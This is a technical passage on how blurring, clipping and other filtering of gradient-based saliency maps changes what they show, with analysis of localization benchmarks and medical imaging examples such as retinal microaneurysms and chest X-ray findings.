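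The theorems of Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, concern only the second kind. They treat the model's output as a sum of waves, each completing some number of cycles ω per unit of pixel value. A faster wave has steeper slopes, so taking the gradient multiplies each wave by $2\pi\omega$. One theorem therefore describes the gradient as a high-pass filter. The other states that averaging over random perturbations is a low-pass filter. For SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise, the two factors together are

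$$\underbrace{2\pi\omega}_{\text{gradient}}\;\times\;\underbrace{e^{-2\pi^2\tau^2\omega^2}}_{\text{noise}}$$

The second factor has the same form as the response of a spatial blur, with the noise level $\tau$ in place of the filter width. The product is small for very slow and very fast waves, and largest at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\tau)$. SmoothGrad is therefore a band-pass filter whose band depends on the noise level. At 10% noise, the band is centered on waves that complete about 1.6 cycles between black and white.

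This can reverse the ranking of two pixels, much as a spatial blur did with the spot and the disk. Suppose the output goes through one cycle as pixel A goes from black to white, and through three cycles of the same height as pixel B does. At their steepest points, B's gradient is three times A's. Noise of 10% leaves A with 82% of its gradient and B with 17%, so A's gradient is now larger, at 0.82 times its original value compared with 0.51 for B on the same scale. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur when SmoothGrad averages squared gradients. They propose either choosing the noise level by a fixed rule or averaging over many levels, a method they call SpectralLens.

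The proof for perturbations requires noise with a probability density, such as Gaussian noise, so it does not cover the on-off masks of methods like RISE. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also relies on a strong assumption of linearity, which is most reasonable for small perturbations.

Neither theorem proves that a saliency map will look speckled. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer the gradient's high-pass effect as a reason for scattered maps, and they observe that features which change quickly across the image also tend to be high-frequency for the model. They support this link with example images. It can't be a strict rule, because the output of the linear model with alternating weights has no fast waves, yet its map is a checkerboard.

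Signs can cancel in this kind of averaging too, when a pixel's gradient is positive for some noisy images and negative for others. Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring each gradient before averaging, which prevents cancellation as taking absolute values does before a blur. On a vision transformer, squaring raised SmoothGrad's score in a pixel insertion test from 0.230 to 0.375 and left its deletion score almost unchanged. Preventing cancellation may not account for all of the gain, because they ranked the unsquared gradients with the most negative first, so squaring also moves strongly positive pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

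The term "low-pass filtering" can therefore mislead. Wróbel and colleagues use it for the last step of DAVE, their method for vision transformers, which averages over noisy inputs instead of blurring the finished map. The step works like SmoothGrad, except that it leaves out the part of the derivative that describes how the layers would change. They prove in an appendix that averaging with Gaussian noise amounts to a convolution over the space of inputs. For ordinary transformers, they use a variant that also fades the image by up to half as it adds noise, so the average also reflects how the model treats faded images, which goes beyond the smoothing in the proof.

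## How much more of the evidence does a blurred map show?

Blurring can make a map much more reliable at showing which part of an image supports a label, as long as positive and negative attributions can cancel during the blur. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested this on grids of four photographs in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, and Rao and colleagues repeated the tests on deeper networks in 2023. Their score measures where the positive attribution lies rather than coverage, so a map with one bright pixel in the right photograph and nothing else visible could get a perfect score. A direct measurement of coverage exists for clipping, which caps the largest attributions without moving them, but only for one photograph.

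### The grid test

To build a grid, Rao and colleagues took four ImageNet photographs of different classes and arranged them in a 2 by 2 square, 448 pixels wide. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. An explanation method then produced a map for one of the four labels, and the score was the share of positive attribution in the matching cell:

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

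Here $x_i$ is the cell that holds the correct photograph and $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its positive attribution evenly scores 0.25. Each method produced 2,000 maps.

In raw maps from Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, positive attribution was almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one.

A faithful map can still score low, because every photograph in the grid can influence the output. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog raised the model's output for the other, and a faithful map would show this. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test, DiFull, in which three of the four cells cannot affect the output, so any attribution to them is an error. They did this by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each cell its own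 classifier.

On DiFull, raw Integrated Gradients and input times gradient scored almost perfectly, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM did worse. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners of the grid, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could influence the output. Grad-CAM gives each visual pattern a single weight for the whole grid, so it highlights the pattern wherever it occurs.

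On the ordinary grid, the wrong photographs are connected to the output, and they contain many pixels that raise the score and many that lower it. The raw maps' poor scores there therefore do not come from marking pixels unconnected to the output.

### Localization improves as the blur gets wider

Rao and colleagues then blurred the maps from both methods and called the results S-IntGrad and S-IxG. They used Gaussian kernels $K$ pixels wide with a standard deviation $\sigma = K/4$. The largest kernel, at $K = 257$, had a $\sigma$ of about 64 pixels. Each kernel stops about $2\sigma$ from its center.

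On VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16, both methods located the right photograph better as the kernel grew. At $K = 257$, S-IntGrad scored higher than Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer, even though Grad-CAM has the easier task. Grad-CAM explains only the end of the network, where the values already respond to large features, whereas S-IntGrad traces the output back to the pixels.

The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues measured this with the Spearman rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlations on the 2023 networks were:

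| $K$ | σ (pixels) | S-IntGrad, VGG19 | S-IntGrad, ResNet152 | S-IxG, VGG19 | S-IxG, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no blur | – | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 32 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 64 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

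The smaller networks in the 2022 study gave similar results. For S-IntGrad on VGG11, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.80 at $K = 129$ and then fell to 0.71 at $K = 257$.

On VGG19, a σ of 8 produces about two thirds of the total rise, and a σ of 16 produces more than 90% of it. A wider blur therefore does little to make the map behave more like Grad-CAM's. The correlation falls at the widest setting, where localization on VGG19 is best, so closer agreement with Grad-CAM does not always mean better localization.

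These correlations do not show that the maps look alike. If both methods score well on a photograph of a lone bird and poorly on one of a cluttered street, their scores will correlate even if they highlight different parts of the bird. Rao and colleagues also compared the maps by eye at $K = 129$ and found that both methods' maps concentrated on similar regions, including in images where Grad-CAM located the right photograph poorly. The blurred maps were somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's.

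Blurring with a kernel of 129 pixels also beat SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, in three of four comparisons. The comparisons tested Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, each on VGG11 and ResNet18. The exception was input times gradient on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues ran SmoothGrad at the best of several noise levels between 1% and 30%, but with only 15 noisy copies per image. Smilkov and colleagues found that results level off at around 50 copies, so more copies might have narrowed the gap.

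Rao and colleagues also say that blurring, unlike SmoothGrad, has no settings to choose, but in their own results, changing the kernel size moves the correlation on VGG19 from 0.35 to 0.78.

### The gain comes from cancellation

A blur can change the score even though it preserves a map's total, because Rao and colleagues blurred the signed attributions and counted only the positive values afterwards.

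Suppose the right cell of a grid contains +60 and −40 in total, while each of the other three contains +50 and −50. The raw score is 60 out of 210, or 0.29, barely above chance. Blurring makes neighboring positives and negatives cancel, and might leave +22 and −2 in the right cell and +5 and −5 in each of the others. Each cell's net total is unchanged, but the score rises to 22 out of 37, or 0.59.

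Dropping the negative values before blurring would still leave the cells with 60, 50, 50 and 50, apart from leakage across the borders. The score would barely change, and this leakage would usually pull it towards 0.25. So the improvement that Rao and colleagues found does not extend to heatmaps whose negative values are discarded or made positive before the blur.

Their pictures show the cancellation. In a grid with a dog and a wolf, the raw input times gradient map for the dog's label had strong attributions on both animals. After a blur with $K = 129$, only the dog had positive attributions. Averaged over the whole dataset, positive attributions became more concentrated in the correct cell, and negative ones outside it, as the kernel grew.

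So a blurred map shows more of the net evidence and less of the gross evidence. In the numerical example, the raw map contains 210 units of positive attribution and the blurred map only 37. If the missing units were noise, the viewer loses nothing. But if the wolf's ears supported the label "dog" while its muzzle counted against it, the blurred map shows only that the wolf contributed little overall.

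Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives further evidence that the signs matter. LRP passes the output score backward through the network by fixed rules. Rao and colleagues found that a version that ignores negative contributions in the convolutional layers located the right photograph well at the input, without blur. Versions that gave positive and negative contributions almost equal weight did poorly. The successful version probably works by carrying the signs from the last layer, where they are already well separated, down to the pixels.

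LRP localized well but was not faithful. When Rao and colleagues altered a network without changing any of its outputs, LRP placed nearly all of its attribution on cells that could not influence the output.

### Why the sum over a neighborhood means something

Rao and colleagues think the blur works because it approximates how much each region contributes to the output. A network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is piecewise linear, meaning that near any given image $x$ it is exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

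$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

The weights $w_i$ are the gradient, so each term $w_i x_i$ is the input-times-gradient attribution of pixel $i$. If the constant $b$ is small, the attributions add up to the output. A single term gives little information by itself, because a large positive term may have an equally large negative one beside it.

The same reasoning applies to one position in the last convolutional layer. That position responds to a limited part of the image, its receptive field, and the attributions for its response add up to that response. If receptive fields are small, the sum of the attributions over a neighborhood is close to the neighborhood's contribution to the final score. A Gaussian blur computes a weighted version of this sum around every pixel, so its best width should be similar to the size of the region that strongly affects one position.

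This explanation depends on the network treating distant parts of the image separately, and deep networks may not. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) studied which pixels affect each position in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet101, some positions responded to one part of an animal, such as a bear's ear, while others drew on its whole body and the background. In a shallow face-recognition network, the regions affecting each position stayed local, but in deeper ones they grew and shifted towards the center of the face. A blur can still add up the attributions in such a network, but the sum no longer corresponds to one position's response. These results come from pictures of individual cases, so they do not show how often the problem occurs.

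### Batch normalization is an exception

Blurring did not help input times gradient on ResNets. The correlation for S-IxG on ResNet152 never exceeds 0.18 in the table. S-IntGrad did improve on both ResNets, so the problem is specific to the explanation method.

Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which most ResNets use and the standard VGG networks do not. A batch normalization layer shifts each feature so that its values center on zero, rescales them, and adds a learned constant. A feature that was always positive is then positive for some inputs and negative for others. The next layer multiplies the feature by a weight, so the sign of its contribution changes too. Rao and colleagues argue that the information about whether a feature counts for or against the label is then partly in the constants, which input times gradient ignores.

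For example, suppose a feature averages 10, and the network subtracts 10 from it and multiplies the result by 2. A value of 11 adds 2 to the output and a value of 9 subtracts 2. But the gradient is 2 in both cases, so input times gradient gives 22 and 18, both strongly positive. It leaves out the constant $b$, which is −20 here. Blurring cannot restore this constant, because it only averages attributions that already lack it.

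To test their suspicion, Rao and colleagues ran S-IxG on a VGG19 with batch normalization. Larger kernels brought no systematic improvement, just as on the ResNets. This is good evidence for their suspicion because the two versions of VGG19 otherwise have the same architecture, though their trained weights also differ.

Integrated Gradients probably avoids the problem because its attributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline, so any constant the network adds to both outputs cancels. With input times gradient, the sum is off by an amount that can change from one image to the next.

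The exception matters because many convolutional networks use batch normalization. Rao and colleagues left vision transformers for future work, so their results do not show whether a blur would help with those models.

### The test hardly penalizes lost detail

At $K = 257$, σ is 64 pixels and each photograph is 224 pixels wide. With a full Gaussian of that width, a pattern would have to repeat about every 340 pixels to keep half its height. Stopping the kernel at 2σ lowers that spacing to a little over 300 pixels, which is still wider than the photograph. The blurred map can therefore show which photograph matters, and roughly which side of it, but not an outline such as a dog's.

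The grid test does not measure this loss because it adds up the positive attribution in each cell. A precise outline of the dog and a shapeless blob in the same cell can get the same score. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot test whether the attributions inside the right cell are correct, because nobody knows what they should be.

The only harm from blurring that the test measures is leakage across the borders between cells. Scores on DiFull dropped slightly after blurring because some attribution spread from the connected cell into cells that could not affect the output. If positive attribution filled the connected cell evenly, about 10% of it would leak into other cells at $K = 129$ and about 20% at $K = 257$. Much less leaks when the attribution lies near the middle of the cell. Attribution at a single point in the exact center would not leak at all at $K = 129$, since the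 kernel reaches only 64 pixels and the nearest border is 112 pixels away.

The test thus supports a wide blur for a coarse question, such as which of several large objects led to the label, but not for a map of a lesion or a road sign, where a σ of 64 pixels would remove most of what the viewer needs to see.

### A heavy blur can highlight an entire face

Zhang and Günther looked at what happens within a single object. Their method, FAME, uses the gradient to change an image in up to 500 small steps to lower a chosen output. The absolute change at each pixel becomes the raw map, which they blur and rescale so that the largest value is 1.

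One test compared several filter widths on a portrait from AR Face, a dataset that includes people wearing sunglasses and scarves. The map marked the parts of the face that led a face-recognition network to match two photographs as the same person. With little blur, the map was noisy, although its strongest values were already around the tip of the nose and the mouth. A moderate blur joined the scattered points into regions over the nose, mouth and cheeks, and weakened isolated responses on the forehead and chin. With the heaviest blur, the map highlighted almost the whole face.

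Rao and colleagues found improvement up to a σ of 64, while FAME's map of a face became useless at a much smaller σ. One reason is that a mouth is much smaller than a photograph in a grid. The other is that FAME takes absolute values before it blurs, so positive and negative responses can't cancel. A wide filter then spreads them all outward until the gaps between them fill in.

Some of the area that blurring adds may come from faint responses that are now visible, but some comes from strong responses spreading into their surroundings. The blurred map alone does not distinguish the two.

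Zhang and Günther used a σ of 7.7 in their main experiments, wider than the setting they thought gave a good balance between smoothness and precise location on the portrait. They chose it partly to make their maps easier to compare with those of Grad-CAM and related methods, and they recommend smaller widths for tasks that need finer detail.

At this width, FAME's maps overlapped more with hand-drawn object boxes on ImageNet than Grad-CAM's did. With a low threshold for what counts as highlighted, the overlap was 46% of the combined area for FAME and 39% for Grad-CAM. Without scores for unblurred FAME maps, it is unclear how much of this difference is due to the blur.

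### A single pixel can decide the pointing game

The filter width also affects the pointing game, a common localization test. As *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes it, the test takes the highest-scoring pixel in a map and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside a box around an object of the right class. The procedure has no smoothing step, so blurring the map first adds a choice that can change the result.

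Suppose an object contains a 60-by-60 block of pixels that each score 1, and one pixel in the background scores 25. The raw map misses the object. After a blur with σ = 4, the lone pixel falls to about 0.25 while the block still peaks at about 1, so the map now scores a hit. A blur can also turn a hit into a miss. If the object contains a small, bright spot and the background contains a large, dimmer disk, the raw map scores a hit, but blurring can leave the spot fainter than the disk.

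Blurring therefore changes the test from checking whether the strongest pixel is on the object to checking whether the strongest neighborhood is. Neither version measures coverage, because one visible pixel is enough for a hit.

Studies also use the name "pointing game" for different tests. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) used it for a test of how much a box around the highlighted area overlaps an annotated box. The study left out gradient maps on the grounds that highlighting only the edges of objects is not enough for this test. A fair comparison of pointing-game results has to include the scoring rule, the filter width, and whether the blur came before or after taking absolute values.

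### Clipping shows more without moving anything

If $c$ is the clipping threshold, a positive attribution $a$ gets a brightness of

$$255\times\frac{\min(a,c)}{c}$$

In the fireboat map, the 99th percentile is about a fifth of the largest attribution, so clipping there cut the brightness ratio from 25 to 5. Clipping makes every pixel below the threshold five times brighter without moving it.

In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the visible pixels hold little more than 7.7% of the attribution before clipping and 75% of the positive attribution after it. These figures give only a rough idea of the gain in coverage, because they come from one photograph and the share a person notices also depends on the screen and the picture underneath.

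The earlier example of a 60 by 60 block of ones with a central pixel of 25 shows how clipping differs from blurring. If the map is 224 pixels wide, the 99th percentile is 1, so clipping there gives the entire block a brightness of 255. The blur softened the block's edges and left its center slightly brighter, whereas clipping keeps the edges sharp and makes the central pixel look the same as the rest.

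Clipping can also bring out small features that a wide blur would flatten. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a retinal map in which linear scaling left many microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, too dark to see. When they capped values above the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero, the map highlighted the microaneurysms.

However, clipping brightens faint noise along with faint evidence, because it depends only on the size of each attribution. It does not average out a checkerboard or let the positive and negative pixels on a wolf cancel. In the grid test, a raw map with positive attribution all over the wrong photographs would still have it after clipping, and more of it would be visible. Clipping is thus the more direct remedy when a few extreme pixels hide the rest of the map, while a signed blur helps when the pixels are visible but their contributions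 are meaningful only when added together.

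## Which boundaries and small details does filtering remove?

Filtering fades or deletes the parts of a map that are narrower than the filter, and in some medical images, details that small are the evidence for the diagnosis. For example, doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, by the type and extent of the lesions. A mild case may show only a few microaneurysms, which look like tiny red dots.

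### Red dots one or two pixels wide

Gondal, Köhler and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly-Supervised Localization of Diabetic Retinopathy Lesions in Retinal Fundus Images*, trained a network on about 71,000 retinal photographs labelled with disease severity but not lesion positions. They mapped where the network detected disease using class activation maps, which, like Grad-CAM maps, come from the last convolutional layer. They removed the strides from two early layers to get a finer grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell still covered 16 by 16 pixels of their 512-pixel-wide images, so a dot two pixels wide filled less than 2% of a cell.

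They then compared the maps with expert markings on a separate set of 89 photographs. They highlighted every area above 65% of a map's maximum and used two rules to count the lesions found. The strict rule required an overlap of at least 50%, and the lenient rule required a single pixel of overlap.

| Lesion | Found, strict rule | Found, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhages | 72% | 91% |
| Soft exudates (pale patches) | 71% | 89% |
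| Hard exudates (fatty deposits) | 47% | 87% |
| Small red dots | 21% | 52% |

Detection of hard exudates improves the most under the lenient rule, so the highlighted areas often touched them without matching their extent. Detection of the red dots is poor under both rules, and the highlighted areas missed about half of them completely. An earlier method found 61% of the dots, but with ten false alarms per image, compared with two or fewer here.

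Gondal and colleagues often saw dots only one or two pixels wide. They suspected that the result was poor because the network compresses the image from layer to layer, which may destroy information about very small regions, and because the heatmaps were too coarse to mark such regions precisely. Neither cause involves blurring the finished map.

### Detail can disappear before any filter

A small detail can disappear inside the network, in the step that turns the network's values into a map, or in a filter applied afterwards. Only detail lost in the filter can be recovered, by going back to the raw map.

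*Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) describes how small lesions are lost inside networks that learn from expert outlines to mark lesions in brain scans. The standard networks did not respond at all to the small lesions they missed, so lowering the detection threshold could not recover them. One small lesion made up only 0.07% of the diseased volume in its scan, although it was one of 59 lesions. Training a network to get as much of the volume right as possible barely penalizes it for missing a lesion that small.

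Small lesions are difficult to detect, even for systems designed to find them. *Lesion Detection in CT with Frozen Self-Distilled Features* (2026) reports a detection score of 0.537 for lesions under 6 millimeters and 0.760 for those above 30 millimeters, although only a few dozen test lesions were that large. The trouble saliency maps have with small findings is therefore probably due in part to the networks they explain.

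In other cases the network's early layers still contain the detail, but the explanation method uses a later, coarser layer. Yao, Prosky and colleagues addressed this for chest X-rays, where a lung nodule can be as small as a few millimeters, in *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018). They built a network that combines its coarse layers with finer ones and produces maps of 64 by 64 cells, compared with 32 by 32 for the finest earlier maps they knew of.

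*Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to retinal photographs 1024 pixels wide. The model computes its grade only from patterns detected on two grids, with cells 8 and 16 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the responses matched expert markings by average precision, which is 1 if every lesion pixel ranks above every other pixel. For microaneurysms, the model reached about 0.42 on one dataset and 0.61 on another, although it was trained without lesion markings. However, they did not use the mildest cases to teach the model which images contain lesions, because the microaneurysms in those cases might be too small for the grids.

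On a third dataset, Grad-CAM did better than Zhang and colleagues' model for several types of lesion. They note that the markings in this dataset are much larger, which makes the scores hard to compare. With all images resized to a width of 1280 pixels, the median microaneurysm covered 12 and 21 square pixels in the first two datasets and 78 in the third. Disks with those areas would be about 4, 5 and 10 pixels across. At a width of 512 pixels, the disks for the first two datasets would be roughly 2 pixels across, consistent with what Gondal and colleagues saw.

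Suppose a raw map marked a microaneurysm of each of these sizes with an evenly bright disk. After a Gaussian blur with σ = 4, the centers of the disks would keep about 11%, 19% and 54% of their brightness. The same filter would therefore nearly erase the lesion as outlined by one group of experts, but keep more than half of its central brightness as outlined by another.

Comparing the raw map with the filtered one shows what the filter removed. If a dot is missing from both maps, one can paint over it in the photograph and run the model again. A change in the output suggests that the network used the dot and the explanation method failed to show it. If the output stays the same, the network may not have used the dot, or other dots of the same kind may have been enough to produce the label.

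Zhang and colleagues also blurred the photographs, which shows how much the grades depend on fine detail. The score for agreement with the correct grades fell from 0.690 to 0.609 for a version of their model without special training for poor images, but by only 0.004 for the full model, which had seen blurred photographs in training. The first drop therefore came at least partly from unfamiliar inputs, and a model can learn to grade from what remains after a mild blur. A blurred map may then lose little of what the full model used.

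### Small and thin findings on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide the reference, and a separate group outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower on average than the benchmark group's, and 76% lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred several times in one image.

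A network can recognize thin support devices, such as tubes and wires, even when its map fails to locate them. The network distinguished images with and without devices almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 out of 1, but the brightest pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device in only 36% of cases. This suggests that the coarse map, not the network, missed the devices. Saporta and colleagues caution that it is difficult to know which of the two caused the misses. The network might also recognize such patients by something other than the device.

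*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) avoids reading a coarse layer by changing the classifier. It cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results, so each patch's score is exactly its contribution to the decision. On the ten findings with expert outlines, it classified images about as well as an ordinary network. The brightest pixel in its map fell on a support device in 67% of cases, compared with 27% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 93% for a radiologist.

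The patches were 64 pixels wide on 512-pixel images, so this improvement did not require a finely detailed map. A coarse map can show where a thin tube is without showing its shape. When both the network and the radiologists reported the finding, the patch maps overlapped less with the radiologists' outlines than the Grad-CAM maps did (0.164 compared with 0.227).

*CLARiTy* (2025) describes a vision transformer that labels chest X-rays and uses its own heatmaps to draw boxes around findings. The paper breaks the results down by size. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the expert's box is at least half of their combined area.

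| | Input 224 pixels wide | Input 512 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, findings under 0.5% of the image | 6% | 17% |
| Correct, findings of 10% or more | 64% | 64% |
| Missed, out of the 74 findings under 1% | 70 | 64 |

The larger input nearly triples the success rate for the smallest findings, but the model still misses most of them, partly because the rule is much harder to satisfy for a small box. On an image 224 pixels wide, a finding that covers 0.5% of the area is about 16 pixels across. A perfectly centered box fails if it extends just over 3 pixels too far on every side, which a modest blur could easily cause. The same error would hardly matter for a finding 70 pixels across.

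A heatmap can also locate a small lesion but exaggerate its size. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that a chest X-ray system developed in Thailand located 83% of lung nodules, but only 13% of the highlighted area lay on the nodule. The heatmaps have a fixed scale, so they cover an area much larger than a small lesion. A reader could trust such a map for a nodule's approximate position but not for its size.

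Pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, shows how hard it is to recover a narrow shape. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight saliency methods with a network trained directly on expert outlines. On a measure similar to average precision, the saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while the trained network scored 0.404. Averaging the outlines from other patients scored 0.142, better than several of the saliency methods.

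For pneumonia, the experts had drawn boxes instead of outlines. The best saliency method scored 0.519, which is 87% of the 0.596 scored by a network trained on the boxes. For pneumothorax, where the experts had drawn outlines, the best saliency method reached only 55% of the trained network's score. The diseases and datasets also differ, so the need to match an exact outline may explain only part of this gap.

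### What ophthalmologists preferred

Most of these maps were coarse from the start, so their failures do not show what a filter removes from a detailed map. A retinal study by Sundararajan and colleagues came closer, because its doctors compared different displays of the same attributions. Five board-certified ophthalmologists took part, with two assessing each image. Each doctor first graded the photograph for diabetic retinopathy, then saw two displays of the map side by side in random order. The doctor chose the display that better supported the assessment and could give reasons, such as one display missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

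In the first comparison, described earlier, the doctors viewed 87 images and preferred the plain map to the clipped one about two to one. In the other third of cases, they preferred the clipped map largely because the plain map missed some features. When the plain map already showed the essential features, the extra ones in the clipped map mostly seemed irrelevant.

The second comparison tested the clipped map against outlines of its important regions on 51 images. To draw the outlines, the researchers cleaned the map with closing and opening, grouped the remaining pixels into connected regions, kept the regions with the highest total attribution and drew their borders. Doctors preferred the outlines about two to one, even though the outlines missed important features more often than the clipped map. In 31 of the 36 trials where doctors preferred the clipped map, they gave features missed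 by the outlines as a reason.

Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the cleaning step removed small features before the outlines were drawn. Morphological opening with a window 3 pixels wide deletes every bright spot narrower than 3 pixels, however high its score. Ranking regions by total attribution may also have contributed, since a microaneurysm has few pixels and so a small total, even if each pixel scores highly.

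The study therefore shows that experts like a clean display unless it leaves out something they consider important. It tested clipping and morphological cleaning, not a Gaussian blur. It also measured preference rather than diagnostic accuracy, which Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to measure but considered beyond the study's scope. The doctors had too little time to compare the plain maps directly with the outlines. The study's error margins treat every judgment as independent, but the same five people made them all, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

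The doctors had already graded the photograph when they saw the maps, so they could notice if a lesion was missing from a map. Someone who uses the map to decide where to look might never find that lesion.

### Which side of a boundary mattered

Losing an edge matters when the evidence lies along a boundary. For example, radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. Wienholt and colleagues note that people usually outline the whole heart, while saliency methods typically highlight only the edges that matter most to the model. A reader may then want to know whether the model responded to the heart or to the lung tissue beside it.

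Suppose one network relies on a strip 4 pixels wide just inside the heart's edge, and another on an equally wide strip just outside it. Their raw maps share no highlighted pixels. After a blur with σ = 4, about a third of each map's attribution lies on the wrong side of the edge, and the two maps overlap by 63%. With σ = 8, they overlap by 80%. The peaks are still 4 pixels apart, but a viewer would need to know exactly where the heart's edge is to distinguish the maps.

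An outline drawn around a blurred region can also mislead, because its position depends on the threshold. If a region of uniform attribution with a long, straight edge is blurred with σ = 4, a threshold at half the region's original value puts the outline on the true edge. Lowering the threshold to 20% moves the outline more than 3 pixels outside the edge, so it includes background that had no attribution in the raw map.

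The raw map does not always show which side of an edge mattered either. If the two sides have opposite signs because the network measures the contrast between them, neither side mattered on its own. Changing the image on one side at a time is then a better test than looking more closely at the map.

A sharp boundary in a saliency map can also come from an edge in the image, so it may not mark where the model's evidence ends. In the tests by Arun and colleagues, XRAI was the best saliency method for locating disease. It scores whole regions, which it obtains by dividing the image along visible edges. When the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, XRAI's maps did not change enough to pass their test.

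### Separate findings merge into one

Several microaneurysms close together can look like a single larger lesion in a blurred map. This matters in diabetic retinopathy because the number and type of lesions help determine the grade.

In another hypothetical example, a raw map contains nine single-pixel dots in a 3 by 3 grid, spaced 6 pixels apart. A viewer can count them. A blur with σ = 4 merges them into one round patch whose only peak is at the middle dot. This peak is less than 3% as high as the original dots, but if nothing brighter remains in the map, rescaling returns it to full brightness. The viewer would then see one prominent spot and could easily mistake it for a hemorrhage.

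Larger regions merge when the gap between them is narrow. If two wide regions of uniform saliency lie 4 pixels apart, the same blur raises the saliency in the middle of the gap from zero to 62% of the regions' original value. An outline drawn at a low threshold would then enclose both regions and the gap, even if the healthy tissue in the gap had no influence on the model.

A network can also merge findings itself. In one case from the brain-scan study, an improved network found a lesion of only five voxels (three-dimensional pixels) but joined it to a neighbor 3 millimeters away. A single patch in a map therefore doesn't prove that a filter joined two findings, and this again has to be checked against the raw map.

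### A small shortcut hides behind a large region

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Wienholt and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks detected pneumonia partly from laterality markers, the small letters "L" and "R" that show the patient's left and right on an X-ray. A map that reveals such a marker is valuable because it shows that the model may fail at a hospital that uses different markers.

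To see how a blur could hide a marker, suppose the marker covers a disk 6 pixels across and a region of lung covers a disk 80 pixels across. After a blur with σ = 8, the center of the marker keeps about 7% of its original score, while the center of the lung region keeps its full score. The marker would need to score about 15 times as much per pixel as the lung to look equally bright. If it scored 14 times as much, it would hold about 7% of the map's total attribution but still look slightly dimmer than the lung. A viewer would probably conclude that the model had correctly relied on the lungs.

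Blurring weakens a long shortcut less than a compact one. With σ = 4, a straight line 3 pixels wide keeps about 29% of its peak value, compared with 7% for a round dot of the same width. A chest tube is therefore more likely to remain visible than a letter. Wienholt and colleagues compared four saliency methods. In one X-ray that their networks wrongly labeled as a pneumothorax, the maps from all four methods highlighted a chest tube. The patch map showed the tube's course most clearly, but the coarser Grad-CAM map was enough to raise suspicion.

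Sundararajan and colleagues found a possible shortcut in a retinal map, where the clipped version highlighted a notch in the photograph. The notch is not a sign of disease, but they suggest that cameras of certain makes may have taken more of the pictures with particular grades of retinopathy. Morphological opening could have deleted a feature this small, and the doctors would have had no reason to notice that it was gone.

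Cropping the margins of a map can have the same effect. Wienholt and colleagues kept the patches at the edge of the X-ray so that any markers the network used would show up. Zhang and colleagues instead restricted the model itself to responses from inside the retina, which limits how much a feature at the border can affect the grade. Masking only the finished map would hide such a feature, but the model would still use it.

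## Does a filtered map still describe the model?

A filtered map can still show how a model responds when a whole region of the image changes, but it no longer shows how the model responds to individual pixels. Suppose the gradient of the class score alternates between 6 and −4 along a row of ten pixels. A filter that removes the alternation leaves the average, 1, at every pixel. If all ten pixels get brighter by 0.01, both gradients predict that the score will rise by 0.10. If only the five pixels with a gradient of 6 get brighter, the raw gradient correctly predicts a rise of 0.30 for this small change, but the filtered gradient predicts a rise of 0.05.

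The filtered prediction would be correct for a smoother change. For any symmetric filter $K$, such as a Gaussian blur, and any small change $\varepsilon$ to the image,

$$\sum_i (K\nabla f)_i\,\varepsilon_i=\sum_i (\nabla f)_i\,(K\varepsilon)_i$$

where $f$ is the class score. The left side is the filtered gradient's prediction for the change, and the right side is the raw gradient's prediction for a smoothed version of the change. In the example, smoothing spreads the brightening over all ten pixels, at 0.005 each, and that would indeed raise the score by 0.05.

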